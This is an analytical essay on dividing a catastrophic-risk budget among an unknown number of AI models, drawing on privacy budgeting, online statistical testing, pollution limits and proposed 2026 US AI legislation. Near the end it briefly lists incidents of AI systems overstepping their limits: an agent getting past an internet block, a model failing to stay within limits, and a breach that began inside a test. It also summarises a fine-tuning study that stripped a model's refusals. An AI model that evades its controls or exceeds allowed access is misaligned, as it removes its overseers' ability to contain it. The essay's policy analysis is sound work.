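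Computer scientists working on differential privacy have built systems that hold back a budget in this way. Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person in a dataset. Each new analysis of the same data reveals a little more, and the amounts add up. An organisation therefore sets a total, called a privacy budget, and divides it among analyses without knowing how many there will be.

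Luo, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Budget Scheduling*, built this into software that manages the training of many models on the same stream of user data. The software divides the data into blocks and initially locks each block's privacy budget. Each of the first $N$ training jobs to request a block unlocks $1/N$ of its budget. A job runs immediately if it is among the first $N$ for every block it requests and asks for no more than $1/N$ of each block's budget. Later jobs get only what the first $N$ leave unused.

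A second version unlocks a fixed fraction of the budget per day or month, which would stop an early rush from taking everything but gives weaker guarantees of fairness. For example, a regulator might keep half of an AI budget for newcomers and release a quarter of that half in each year from 2025 to 2028. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 15 newcomers in the rest of 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the following years. Their shares would be $B/120$, $B/256$, $B/320$ and $B/384$, while each of the first 30 models would have $B/60$. This schedule guarantees some budget for newcomers every year, but their shares still shrink if arrivals speed up.

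Once a block of data has no privacy budget left, no further job can use it. *DPack* (2022), a later scheduling system, also assumes this. A company can still keep training models for years, because new users and new data bring fresh budgets. A risk budget isn't replenished this way, because a new AI model threatens the same people as the old ones, and its arrival doesn't make them willing to accept more risk.

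A reserve for newcomers also can't serve as protection against sources that nobody knows about. Hidden models use up part of the risk budget without applying for a share, so if a regulator gives the whole reserve to newcomers that apply and join the list, nothing is left to cover the hidden ones.

### Shares that shrink without end

A regulator can also manage without any forecast. Let the $k$-th source to arrive get the share

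$$b_k = \frac{6B}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The sum $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, so the shares never add up to more than $B$, however many sources there are.

The drawback is that this divides the budget $B$ very unevenly. The first source gets $0.61B$, the second $0.15B$ and the tenth $0.006B$. The first 30 sources together get 98 percent of the budget. The 165th gets about $0.00002B$, roughly 1/270 of an equal share among 165 sources. With a budget of 1 in 1,000 per year, the first source could have a risk of about 1 in 1,600 and the 165th about 1 in 45 million.

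A series that falls more slowly helps somewhat. If the shares are proportional to $k^{-1.6}$ instead of $k^{-2}$, the first source gets $0.44B$ and the 165th gets about $0.00012B$, more than five times as much as before. But shares proportional to $1/k$ would add up to infinity, so the shares in any series have to fall faster than that in the long run, and late sources must end up with less than an equal split would give them.

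Statisticians developed this rule for repeated testing. A statistical test can produce a false positive, such as the finding that a useless drug works. A researcher who runs many tests may want to limit the chance of any false positive to a level $\alpha$, which plays the same role as the risk budget. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) notes that if the number of tests $N$ is known, each test can have a false-positive chance of $\alpha/N$. The chance of any false positive is then at most $\alpha$, by the same inequality that limits total risk to the sum of the risk shares.

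Researchers often don't know in advance how many tests they will run. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium set out in 2011 to study 20,000 strains of mice, each with one gene switched off, over about ten years. Researchers began to analyse the early strains while data on the others were still arriving. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) describes a method for such cases, which the statisticians Foster and Stine had named alpha-spending. The researcher chooses any infinite list of fractions that sum to one and gives the $i$-th test that fraction of $\alpha$. Tian and Ramdas used $6/(\pi^2 i^2)$ in some of their simulations. The chance of any false positive stays at or below $\alpha$ however the tests depend on one another, and a risk budget for models with shared flaws needs the same property.

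As the significance levels for later tests approach zero, a researcher can hardly confirm any new finding, however real it is. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) calls this condition "alpha-death."

The same difficulty affects platform trials, medical studies in which new treatments can join at any time and share one comparison group. Yao, Robertson and Jaki (2026), in *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials*, point out that dividing $\alpha$ by a maximum number $n$ leaves nothing for treatment $n+1$. They also find that a shrinking series gives later treatments too little chance of success. Their method builds on one by Tian and Ramdas that moves down the series only after a result in a middle range, so a clearly strong or clearly weak result doesn't lower the levels for later treatments. However, every treatment's level starts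 somewhat lower, and the guarantee assumes that the treatments' results are independent. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a shared comparison group can break that assumption. A regulator who used this method for AI models with common flaws would lose the plain series' guarantee, which holds even when results are dependent.

Another method, alpha-investing, lets the budget grow again. According to *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016), the remaining budget $W$ changes after test $j$ as follows, where $\alpha_j$ is the level of that test and $b_0$ a fixed reward:

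$$W_j = \begin{cases} W_{j-1} - \dfrac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} & \text{if the test finds nothing} \\[2ex] W_{j-1} + b_0 & \text{if it makes a discovery} \end{cases}$$

Alpha-investing lets a researcher who keeps making discoveries go on testing indefinitely, because it controls roughly the proportion of discoveries that are false, a looser standard than limiting the chance of any false discovery. Each true discovery allows a few more errors. An equivalent rule for AI would allow more catastrophic risk after a run of useful models, and it would no longer limit the chance of at least one catastrophe.

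### Privacy budgets without a last query

Privacy researchers reached the same series on their own path. Farokhi (2019), in *Temporally Discounted Differential Privacy for Evolving Datasets on an Infinite Horizon*, considered an electricity company that publishes statistics from its customers' smart meters for an unknown length of time. The company hides individual households by adding random noise to each report. If the total privacy budget is $\epsilon$ and one household can change a report by at most $\Delta$, noise on the scale of

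$$\frac{\Delta \pi^2 k^2}{6\epsilon}$$

for the $k$-th report is enough to protect the households forever. The 165th report would then need about 27,000 times as much noise as the first. Farokhi concluded that reports under such a rule become meaningless after a while.

His solution was to count old privacy losses less than recent ones, partly because people move house and old data then matters less to them. With a constant discount rate, the noise can stay the same forever. A regulator could discount AI risk this way only if old sources stopped being dangerous, but an old model that anyone can still run is still dangerous.

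*Differential Privacy on Dynamic Data* (2022) describes another way to set a budget when the total number is unknown, which it credits to Chan and others. The method splits an endless stream of data into periods that double in length and gives every period the same privacy budget. This is valid because each record falls into only one period. The method doesn't carry over to AI risk because all AI models expose the same population to risk, so the shares of successive groups of models would add up.

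*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) drops fixed shares. Its "filter" tracks how much privacy loss the analyses have used and cuts off access before the total exceeds the budget. Neither the number of analyses nor the size of each has to be fixed in advance. The paper proves that plain addition remains valid under these conditions, but that a sharper formula researchers often use instead does not. A regulator could run a risk budget the same way, admitting models at their estimated risk until the total reaches $B$ and then admitting no more. This avoids tiny shares, but a few risky early models could use up the whole budget.

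The table shows what each method would give to particular sources, as a percentage of the budget. It assumes that 165 arrive in all.

| Method | 1st source | 30th | 31st | 165th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 30 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares for 165 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Estimate of 30, corrected to 165 after 15 arrivals | 3.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Half the budget held back for 135 newcomers | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
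| Shares in proportion to $1/k^2$ | 61 | 0.068 | 0.063 | 0.0022 |

All of these methods keep the total within $B$ as long as there are shares left to assign and every source stays within its share. Re-estimation and the shrinking series do this without a closed list, so apportionment does not logically require one.

### What the methods take for granted

Instead of a closed list, the methods require three other conditions. Somebody must notice each source when it appears, or it gets no share and its risk is left out of the sum. Somebody must be able to estimate its risk, or nobody can tell whether it is within its share. And somebody must be able to hold the source to that share or keep it out.

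Statisticians satisfy all three conditions almost automatically. A researcher knows which tests she is running, and she sets the chance of a false positive by choosing how strong the evidence must be. She can make that chance one in a million by changing one number. A stricter threshold makes her miss more real effects, but she can always meet the limit.

Privacy engineers have nearly as much control. Luo and colleagues assume that programmers write their training jobs correctly, and that a job will not access the data if the software refuses its request. They admit that programmers are tempted to ask for more than their fair share, because a larger privacy budget makes a model more accurate.

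No AI developer has a comparable dial for the chance of a catastrophe. The five kinds of hazard source also differ in how far they meet the conditions:

| Source | Does anyone see it arrive? | Can anyone estimate its risk? | Can anyone hold it to a share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Usually, if it is released; not reliably if it stays internal | Roughly, and the estimate may be too low | Yes, while the developer keeps the weights |
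| Derivative | If someone publishes it, or makes it on the original developer's servers | Mostly by borrowing the estimate for its parent | Rarely, once the weights are public |
| Open-weight copy | No | For all copies together, at best | No |
| Scaffold | If it is a known product | Only with a particular model, and a better scaffold may follow | If the operator is known |
| Deployment | Where a register covers it | For groups of similar deployments | If the operator is known |

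Unseen sources undermine each method in the same way. If ten private derivatives each had a risk of $B/30$, they would add $B/3$ to the total risk while the official total stayed within budget. Under the shrinking series, they would also have no number $k$, so nobody could say what their share should have been.

Estimation is the hardest condition for frontier models to meet, and growth makes it harder because a smaller share takes more evidence to verify. With a budget of 1 in 1,000, the models with $B/300$ in the corrected estimate have a limit of 1 in 300,000. Confirming that limit with the $3/n$ bound used for reactors would take 900,000 accident-free model-years. The 165th model in the shrinking series would need about 134 million. A developer would have to argue from tests and safeguards instead, and no current risk model can support such an argument at that precision. A regulator might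 therefore set the shares perfectly and still be unable to tell which models comply.

Open weights threaten control more than any other condition. Only the sources in the table with a known operator can respond to a cut, and that operator must hold the weights or at least run the system. This matters especially for re-estimation. Trauth never needed to tighten the limit on a mission that had already flown, because that mission's risk was in the past.

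### Risk that happens once and risk that continues

A Mars lander could contaminate the planet when it arrives. If it lands clean, planners need to count its risk only once, but a released AI model adds risk every year that someone can use it.

COSPAR set one total risk budget for the whole period of exploration. A single continuing source would eventually use up any budget of this kind. A model with a constant risk of 1 in 100,000 per year would use up a total budget of 1 in 1,000 in a century, and halving its annual risk would only extend that to two centuries. An annual budget avoids this because it resets each year, but it has to cover every model still in use, including those from earlier years.

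The difference affects whether a regulator should count models or model-years. If developers withdraw none of the models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, Kumar and Manning's year-end medians add up to about 404 model-years between 2025 and 2028. If a regulator divided a single four-year budget by 165 models and allowed each model that amount every year, the total could reach about 2.4 times the budget, because a model released in 2025 would use its share four times.

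Under an annual budget, withdrawing old models can keep each model's share stable. About 15 new models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest, according to the same forecast. If developers withdrew each of them after two years, about 30 would be in use at any time, and the share could stay at $B/30$ indefinitely. If developers withdrew none, there would be 150 after ten years, and each share would fall to $B/150$. A withdrawn model's share can be reused, unlike a Mars mission's, because the budget covers one year at a time and the model has stopped adding risk.

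Some AI risks do resemble missions. Most of the danger from a training run or a test of hacking ability ends when the run or test does, so a regulator could count each one against the budget once. The saved weights, however, remain a source of risk.

The risk from a released model also changes over time. It may fall as companies repair the security flaws that the model can find. It may also rise when somebody writes a better scaffold, which can improve a model's performance without any new training, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol's game scores. If a developer can't withdraw a model, the model's share of the risk budget at release has to cover the later year when its risk is highest.

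Trauth's correction therefore works differently for permanent sources. In his equation, the budget that past missions didn't use is available to future ones. If 30 permanent models each use $B/30$ per year, they use the whole annual budget every year, which leaves nothing for a 31st. The regulator can admit another model only by cutting the shares of the first 30 or raising $B$.

The regulator can cut a closed model's share, because the developer can add safeguards or restrict access. An open-weight model keeps whatever risk it had, so its share of the budget is permanently used. If developers published the weights of three models a year, and each used $B/30$, those models would use the entire annual budget after ten years. From then on, the regulator would have to refuse every new model, open or closed, or accept a higher total risk.

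## Budgeting without a complete list

Open-weight copies, private derivatives and models in internal tests add to the total risk even if a regulator hasn't given them a share of the budget. A regulator without a complete list of sources can ignore those that are small enough, count the risk from altered models toward the original model's share, hold back part of the budget, or forbid anyone to add a source without permission. American AI bills of 2026 include versions of all of these except holding back part of the budget, which is standard in water pollution limits.

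### Ignoring small sources

Most AI laws and bills start by setting a cut-off for what they cover. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a plan limited to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

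Revenue cut-offs spare small companies a lot of paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the FRONTIER Act, points out that an earlier draft used revenue alone. Under that draft, a well-funded lab with no revenue could have trained frontier models without any obligations to the government. The later version has a basic tier with no revenue floor, so its transparency and incident-reporting duties apply to any developer that trains past the bill's compute threshold.

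A cut-off in a risk budget has to limit the combined risk of all the sources below it. If a regulator ignores $n$ sources and none has a risk above $c$, together they add at most $n \times c$. Suppose the budget is 1 in 1,000 per year and the regulator lets the ignored sources use a tenth of it. If those sources were the 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face, the cut-off would have to be about 1 in 29 billion per year, and no test of a single model could show that its risk is that low.

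One argument that covers the whole group works much better. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the argument is wrong, and let $c$ now be the largest risk that any ignored source has if the argument is right. Then

$$P(\text{any ignored source causes a catastrophe}) \le \varepsilon + n \times c.$$

A speech recogniser cannot plan a cyberattack, so $c$ is practically zero for speech recognisers and their number hardly matters. The regulator only has to be confident in this one argument, instead of making 2.9 million separate judgements.

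The argument is weaker for models close to the dangerous level. One better scaffold or training method could push thousands of similar models past that level at once, so the cut-off has to be well below it, and the regulator has to recheck the cut-off as techniques improve.

A compute cut-off for deciding whom to inspect can be much higher than one for a risk budget. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That makes sense when there are few inspectors. But a risk budget also has to count models below the cut-off, because the 21st model could be nearly as dangerous as the 20th, and if its weights are public, it will still be available after the threshold has risen.

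Radiation protection has a cut-off too. The magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that draft values from the International Commission on Radiological Protection included an exemption level of 0.01 millisieverts (mSv) a year. The annual limit for a member of the public was 1 mSv, so a person would have to be exposed to 100 exempt sources to reach it, and very few people are. Distance doesn't protect people from AI in the same way, because a pandemic that began with one obscure model could reach anybody.

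### Charging a family to its parent

A regulator can count the risk from derivative models against the share of the risk budget given to the model they came from. That share then covers the parent and everything anyone makes from it, so its size depends on the worst modification a capable actor could make. The EU's rule leans this way by default, since ordinary fine-tuning does not create a new provider. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would bring the idea into American law. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the act would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security or public health.

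Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to measure how dangerous an attacker could make them by modifying them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing harmful requests and others to do better at biology or hacking. They left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from a dangerous level and fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change that.

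After mild tuning, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. A family share therefore cannot be set on the assumption that the developer's safeguards will stay in place.

In biology, the altered model improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. In external tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

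The altered model's gain on professional-level hacking puzzles was within the margin of error, every version scored at or below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in both biology and hacking. In biology, High means that a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then released it.

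The study is careful, and it is more informative than counting how often the published version refuses. But it has a basic weakness as a bound on the worst modification, because Wallace and colleagues report the best that one team achieved, and another team might do better. They list reasons they may have fallen short, including small and incomplete training data and simple scaffolds. But they had OpenAI's own training tools, which few attackers in 2025 could have matched.

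That advantage shrinks with time, while the weights stay public for good. Suppose the cost of a given improvement halves every year. An attack that costs $8 million in 2025 would cost $1 million in 2028. To show that an attacker with $1 million will be harmless three years after release, the developer has to test with $8 million. Showing the same for ten years after release would take about $1 billion.

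The halving rate is invented, and nobody knows the real one, but there are signs that it could be fast. In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that existing frontier models were solidly below High for hacking. Thirteen months later OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the level above High. Astra's rating doesn't apply to gpt-oss, but stronger models can help people improve weaker ones. Better scaffolds can also raise a model's performance quickly, as they did when GPT-5.6 Sol's game score tripled. They did little for gpt-oss in 2025, though.

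Some of the protection in the 2025 results comes from the cost of computing. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought this might be feasible for a well-funded group that searches public code for flaws, but would probably deter an intruder who has to stay unnoticed on a live system. As computing gets cheaper, needing that many attempts will deter fewer people.

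A developer could repeat the same test on the same weights every year, using the tools available at the time. This would show how quickly the estimate goes out of date. A regulator could use the trend to set later model families' shares of the risk budget, though this would not help with the family already released.

If a stronger open-weight model appears in 2027, hardly anyone is likely to bother improving gpt-oss for deliberate attacks, and the regulator could move most of its share of the budget to the new model. However, the same reasoning makes every release look harmless next to the one before. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or Critical without any single large step. They judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, but a risk budget has to include all of the risk.

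The study also measures ability, while a share of the risk budget is a probability. Suppose a modified model gives each of 200 groups a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The family could then have an annual risk of 1 in 500, twice an annual budget of 1 in 1,000. With five such groups, the risk would be at most 1 in 20,000. The fine-tuning results could be identical in both cases, so a regulator would need a separate estimate of how many groups could and would make the modification.

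Merged models fit into this scheme if the regulator assigns their risk to every parent model, which counts some risk twice but misses none. Distilled models are harder to include, because the developer of a closed teacher model may not know that the student exists.

### Holding part of the budget back

American regulators of rivers and lakes have to limit pollution that comes partly from sources they cannot list. For a polluted river, they calculate a total maximum daily load, the most of a pollutant that can enter each day without breaking the water-quality standard. EPA's *Program Overview* describes the steps: the regulator estimates how much the water can absorb and how much all the sources add, then divides the permitted amount among them with a margin of safety. A draft memo by the Environmental Protection Agency, EPA (2012), treats the total as a sum:

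$$\text{loading capacity} = \text{wasteload allocations} + \text{load allocations} + \text{margin of safety}$$

Wasteload allocations go to point sources, such as factories and sewage works, which discharge through a pipe and usually need a permit. Load allocations cover diffuse sources, such as rain washing fertiliser off farmland. The fields get an allowance as a group, without anyone listing each one.

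The regulator may also plan for factories that don't exist yet. An old rule from the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources defines "reserve capacity" as the part of the total load that the state keeps for new or expanding point sources. This is separate from the margin of safety. In *Third Party TMDLs*, a set of slides on writing these plans, Werbach (2010) says that the margin accounts for uncertainty, that nobody may use it for later growth, and that it has no commonly accepted size, such as 10 percent.

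A river that can absorb 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day might have 50 kilograms allocated to existing permits, 30 to farmland, 8 to future permits and 12 to a safety margin. If a new factory uses all 8, the 12 are still there in case the estimate for farmland was too low.

An AI risk budget would need the same two reserves, one for new models that apply for a share and one for sources that nobody has noticed. Open-weight copies would correspond to the fields. The analogy fails when the regulator wants to check the result. An inspector can sample the river and find that phosphorus exceeds the limit without knowing which farm it came from. If the regulator underestimated the risk from open-weight copies, there is nothing to sample, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the annual risk was below 1 in 1,000.

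Radiation protection leaves room in a different way, by limiting how much of the total any one source may use. The ICRP has recommended "dose constraints" since 1991, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA 2011). A constraint is a value below which planners should keep all doses. The commission's draft applied it to single sources, separately from the limit on a person's dose from all of them. Nuclear Engineering International mentions earlier proposals for a public constraint of 0.3 mSv a year. With a total limit of 1 mSv a year, three sources could each use their full 0.3 mSv and leave 0.1 mSv for everything else.

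The later draft raised the public constraint to 1 mSv, so a single source could use up the whole limit. The ICRP called these values maximums for "single dominant sources" and expected national authorities to set lower ones, though probably not ten times lower. Under a national constraint above 0.1 mSv, fewer than ten sources could each reach the constraint without their total exceeding the limit.

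A small number is enough because planners only have to count the sources that reach the same person, and one or two usually dominate. An AI regulator would have to count every source, since everyone is exposed to all of them. A cap could still work if the models near the frontier carry most of the risk. With about 15 of them in use, capping each at $B/20$ would leave a quarter of the budget $B$ for older models, derivatives and anything unknown. The regulator would still have to judge whether a quarter is enough.

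### How large the reserve should be

One way to judge the size of a reserve is to compare the nuclear accidents that engineers predicted with those that happened. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so that rate would predict about one meltdown. Five reactors melted down in the three accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

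If all of the excess came from pathways the analysts had missed, their list covered between a fifth and a third of the risk, and a regulator would have needed to hold back between two-thirds and four-fifths of the budget. That is probably too much, because Chernobyl's reactor was not one of the American designs the study examined, and some of the excess may come from wrong estimates for accidents the analysts did list. Some may also be bad luck, since the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 8 percent even if the predicted rate had been right everywhere.

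No such comparison exists for AI catastrophes, because there has been neither an accepted prediction nor a catastrophe. There are smaller incidents, though, and statisticians have a method for estimating from such a record how much is missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War while trying to break the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) gives the formula for the chance that the next observation belongs to a type not seen before:

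$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of observations}}$$

Suppose a regulator has recorded 40 AI incidents and sorted them by the type of source that caused them. If six types have appeared only once, then an estimated $6/40$, or about 15 percent, of the next incidents will come from types not yet on the list.

If each of the 40 incidents is removed from the record in turn, six have a type that doesn't appear among the other 39. Each of those six would have surprised someone who had seen only the rest, so the rate of surprises is 6 in 40, or 15 percent.

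A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new types will turn up. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes it as an extrapolation of expected discoveries. If $\Phi_k$ is the number of types seen $k$ times, and the regulator expects $t$ times as many further incidents as it has recorded, the estimate is

$$\hat{U} = t\,\Phi_1 - t^2\,\Phi_2 + t^3\,\Phi_3 - \dots$$

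Suppose the 40 incidents include six types seen once, four seen twice, two seen three times and one seen 20 times. For the next 20 incidents, $t$ is one half, and the estimate is $3 - 1 + 0.25 = 2.25$, or about two new types. The 15 percent figure implies that about three of the next 20 incidents will come from types the regulator has never seen. The number of new types is slightly lower because a new type can appear more than once.

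If the unseen types are as dangerous as the known ones, a regulator could hold back 15 percent of the budget for them. That number is very rough because it is based on only 40 incidents. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case average squared error is about $0.61/n$ for $n$ observations. For 40 observations, this corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate. A cautious regulator could add two such errors and hold back about 40 percent. The estimate also covers only the total for all unseen types, so the regulator can't use it to divide the reserve among them.

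The method assumes that the observations are a random sample from one unchanging distribution, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) states in its definition. AI incidents do not meet this assumption. Developers release new models every few months, and each can bring kinds of incident that older models could not cause. Incidents also arrive in clusters, and developers notice incidents in their own tests far more often than incidents on private machines.

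A regulator can test for stability by splitting its incident records by date. If four types appeared exactly once among the first 20 incidents, about four of the next 20 should be of types not seen in the first 20. If ten are, the process has changed, and the reserve needs to be larger than the formula gives.

The answer also depends on how the regulator sorts incidents into types. The four AI cases from 2026 in the table of incidents are OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's break-ins, the OpenAI agent that got past an internet block, and GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within its limits. If the cases are sorted by company, only Anthropic appears once, and the estimate is 25 percent. If they are sorted by activity, there are two hacking tests, one training run and one set of internal tests, and the estimate is 50 percent. If they are sorted by model, every case is unique, and the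 estimate is 100 percent. A regulator would have to fix its categories before looking at the data, because otherwise it could choose the ones that gave the reserve it wanted.

The formula predicts a share of incidents without weighting them by severity, and almost all recorded incidents are minor. If unseen types tend to come from more capable models, they might account for 15 percent of incidents but most of the catastrophic risk.

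### A gate on entry

A regulator could reserve much less of its risk budget for unknown sources if the law required anyone who created a source to report it. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models register with an independent body, which would license them on condition that they test models and report incidents, according to a summary from Blumenthal's office. Their later bill would require models above a compute threshold to undergo government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

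Several more proposals appeared in 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) covers the Ban Superintelligence Act, and *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) covers a plan modelled on bank licensing. The table also includes Warner's bill.

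| Proposal | What a developer would need | Could the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before releasing an advanced model | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Tests by government evaluators before internal or outside use | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluation by independent organisations | Yes |
| Secure AI Act | Registration, and access for the National Security Agency 21 days before release | No |
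| Ban Superintelligence Act | A permit to work on AI that a new department defines as advanced | Yes, by refusing the permit |
| National AI Charter Act (outline) | A charter for the company, and approval of high-risk systems before release | Yes |

The federal proposals had not become law by late November 2026, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. But the US government had already shown that it could control the release of AI models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June disclaimed any licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, ending public access to them. OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request and waited for approval to release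 it widely.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, objects that the standards are secret and that a president could use them to reward friends and punish enemies. Secrecy also creates a more practical problem for risk budgeting, because people outside the government who can't see which models have passed can't check that the list is complete or that the shares add up.

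A gate also has to apply early enough. The AI Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast, citing Roll Call, reports that the breach began inside a test with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the event that inspired it. The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use. So would an outline that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November, which includes a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, as summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

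Evaluators need enough time to test each model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity. Warner's bill has a similar gap because it doesn't specify what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days. If the bill applied to the 40 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP that Kumar and Manning's medians imply for 2027, the agency would have two or three under test at any time.

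Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it at the start of 2027, about 64 more models would have crossed that line by mid-2028, on the same forecast.

Approving each model on its own merits does not cap total risk either. Licensing protects a risk budget only if the licensing office must refuse a model once the budget is used up. Hashim and colleagues mention no such rule in the three bills they compare. The closest is a SAFE provision that would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or how much goes into developing frontier models.

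### Reports from computing providers

Any gate depends on developers coming forward, and one could train a model without telling anyone. Large training runs are hard to hide from whoever owns the chips, so several proposals would make cloud companies report them. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring reports on frontier models and computing clusters (Shepardson, *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers*, Reuters). California's failed bill SB 1047 would also have placed duties on computing providers, but the laws that passed, SB 53 and RAISE, bind only developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

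Erben and colleagues describe how such checks could work in Europe. Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary data for billing and monitoring. A customer who rents tens of thousands of connected chips for weeks is probably training a large model. Cloud companies could also verify the identities of their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. President Biden's 2023 executive order required a basic version of this for foreign customers, but Trump later repealed it.

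For declared models, the regulator can compare two estimates of training compute, one from the hardware and one from the size of the model. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two. If a developer used $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and reported $0.7 \times 10^{25}$, the discrepancy would be within that range, and the reported figure would be below the EU threshold.

Erben and colleagues also describe ways around the checks. A developer can split a run among several cloud companies, and a company that owns both the data centre and the model would be reporting on itself. About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate. Erben and colleagues recommend notification when a developer commits its resources to a run, because estimates are reliable by then. This happens only days to two weeks before training begins, which leaves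 a regulator little time to adjust anyone's share.

Hardware thresholds can also miss large training runs. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a US bill, defined a covered data centre as one that can perform $10^{20}$ operations per second and a covered model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A data centre with 90 percent of that capacity, running at a third of its theoretical speed, could train a covered model in less than six weeks without being covered itself.

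Even perfect reporting would cover only people who need a lot of computing. The attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study spent millions of dollars, at most a tenth of the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold. Merging two models or writing a scaffold costs far less. None of these steps would appear in a cloud company's report on large training runs, and people can do many of them on their own machines.

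A licensing office therefore has the most power just before a developer publishes weights. It could refuse publication, or allow it only if the model's share of the risk budget covers the model and all its descendants for as long as people may use them. It has no comparable power over weights that are already public, or over a foreign developer that publishes without asking. If the office opened in January 2027, gpt-oss, DeepSeek's R1 and thousands of their descendants would already be on private computers, and the office would have to subtract its best estimate of their combined risk from the budget before granting the first licence.
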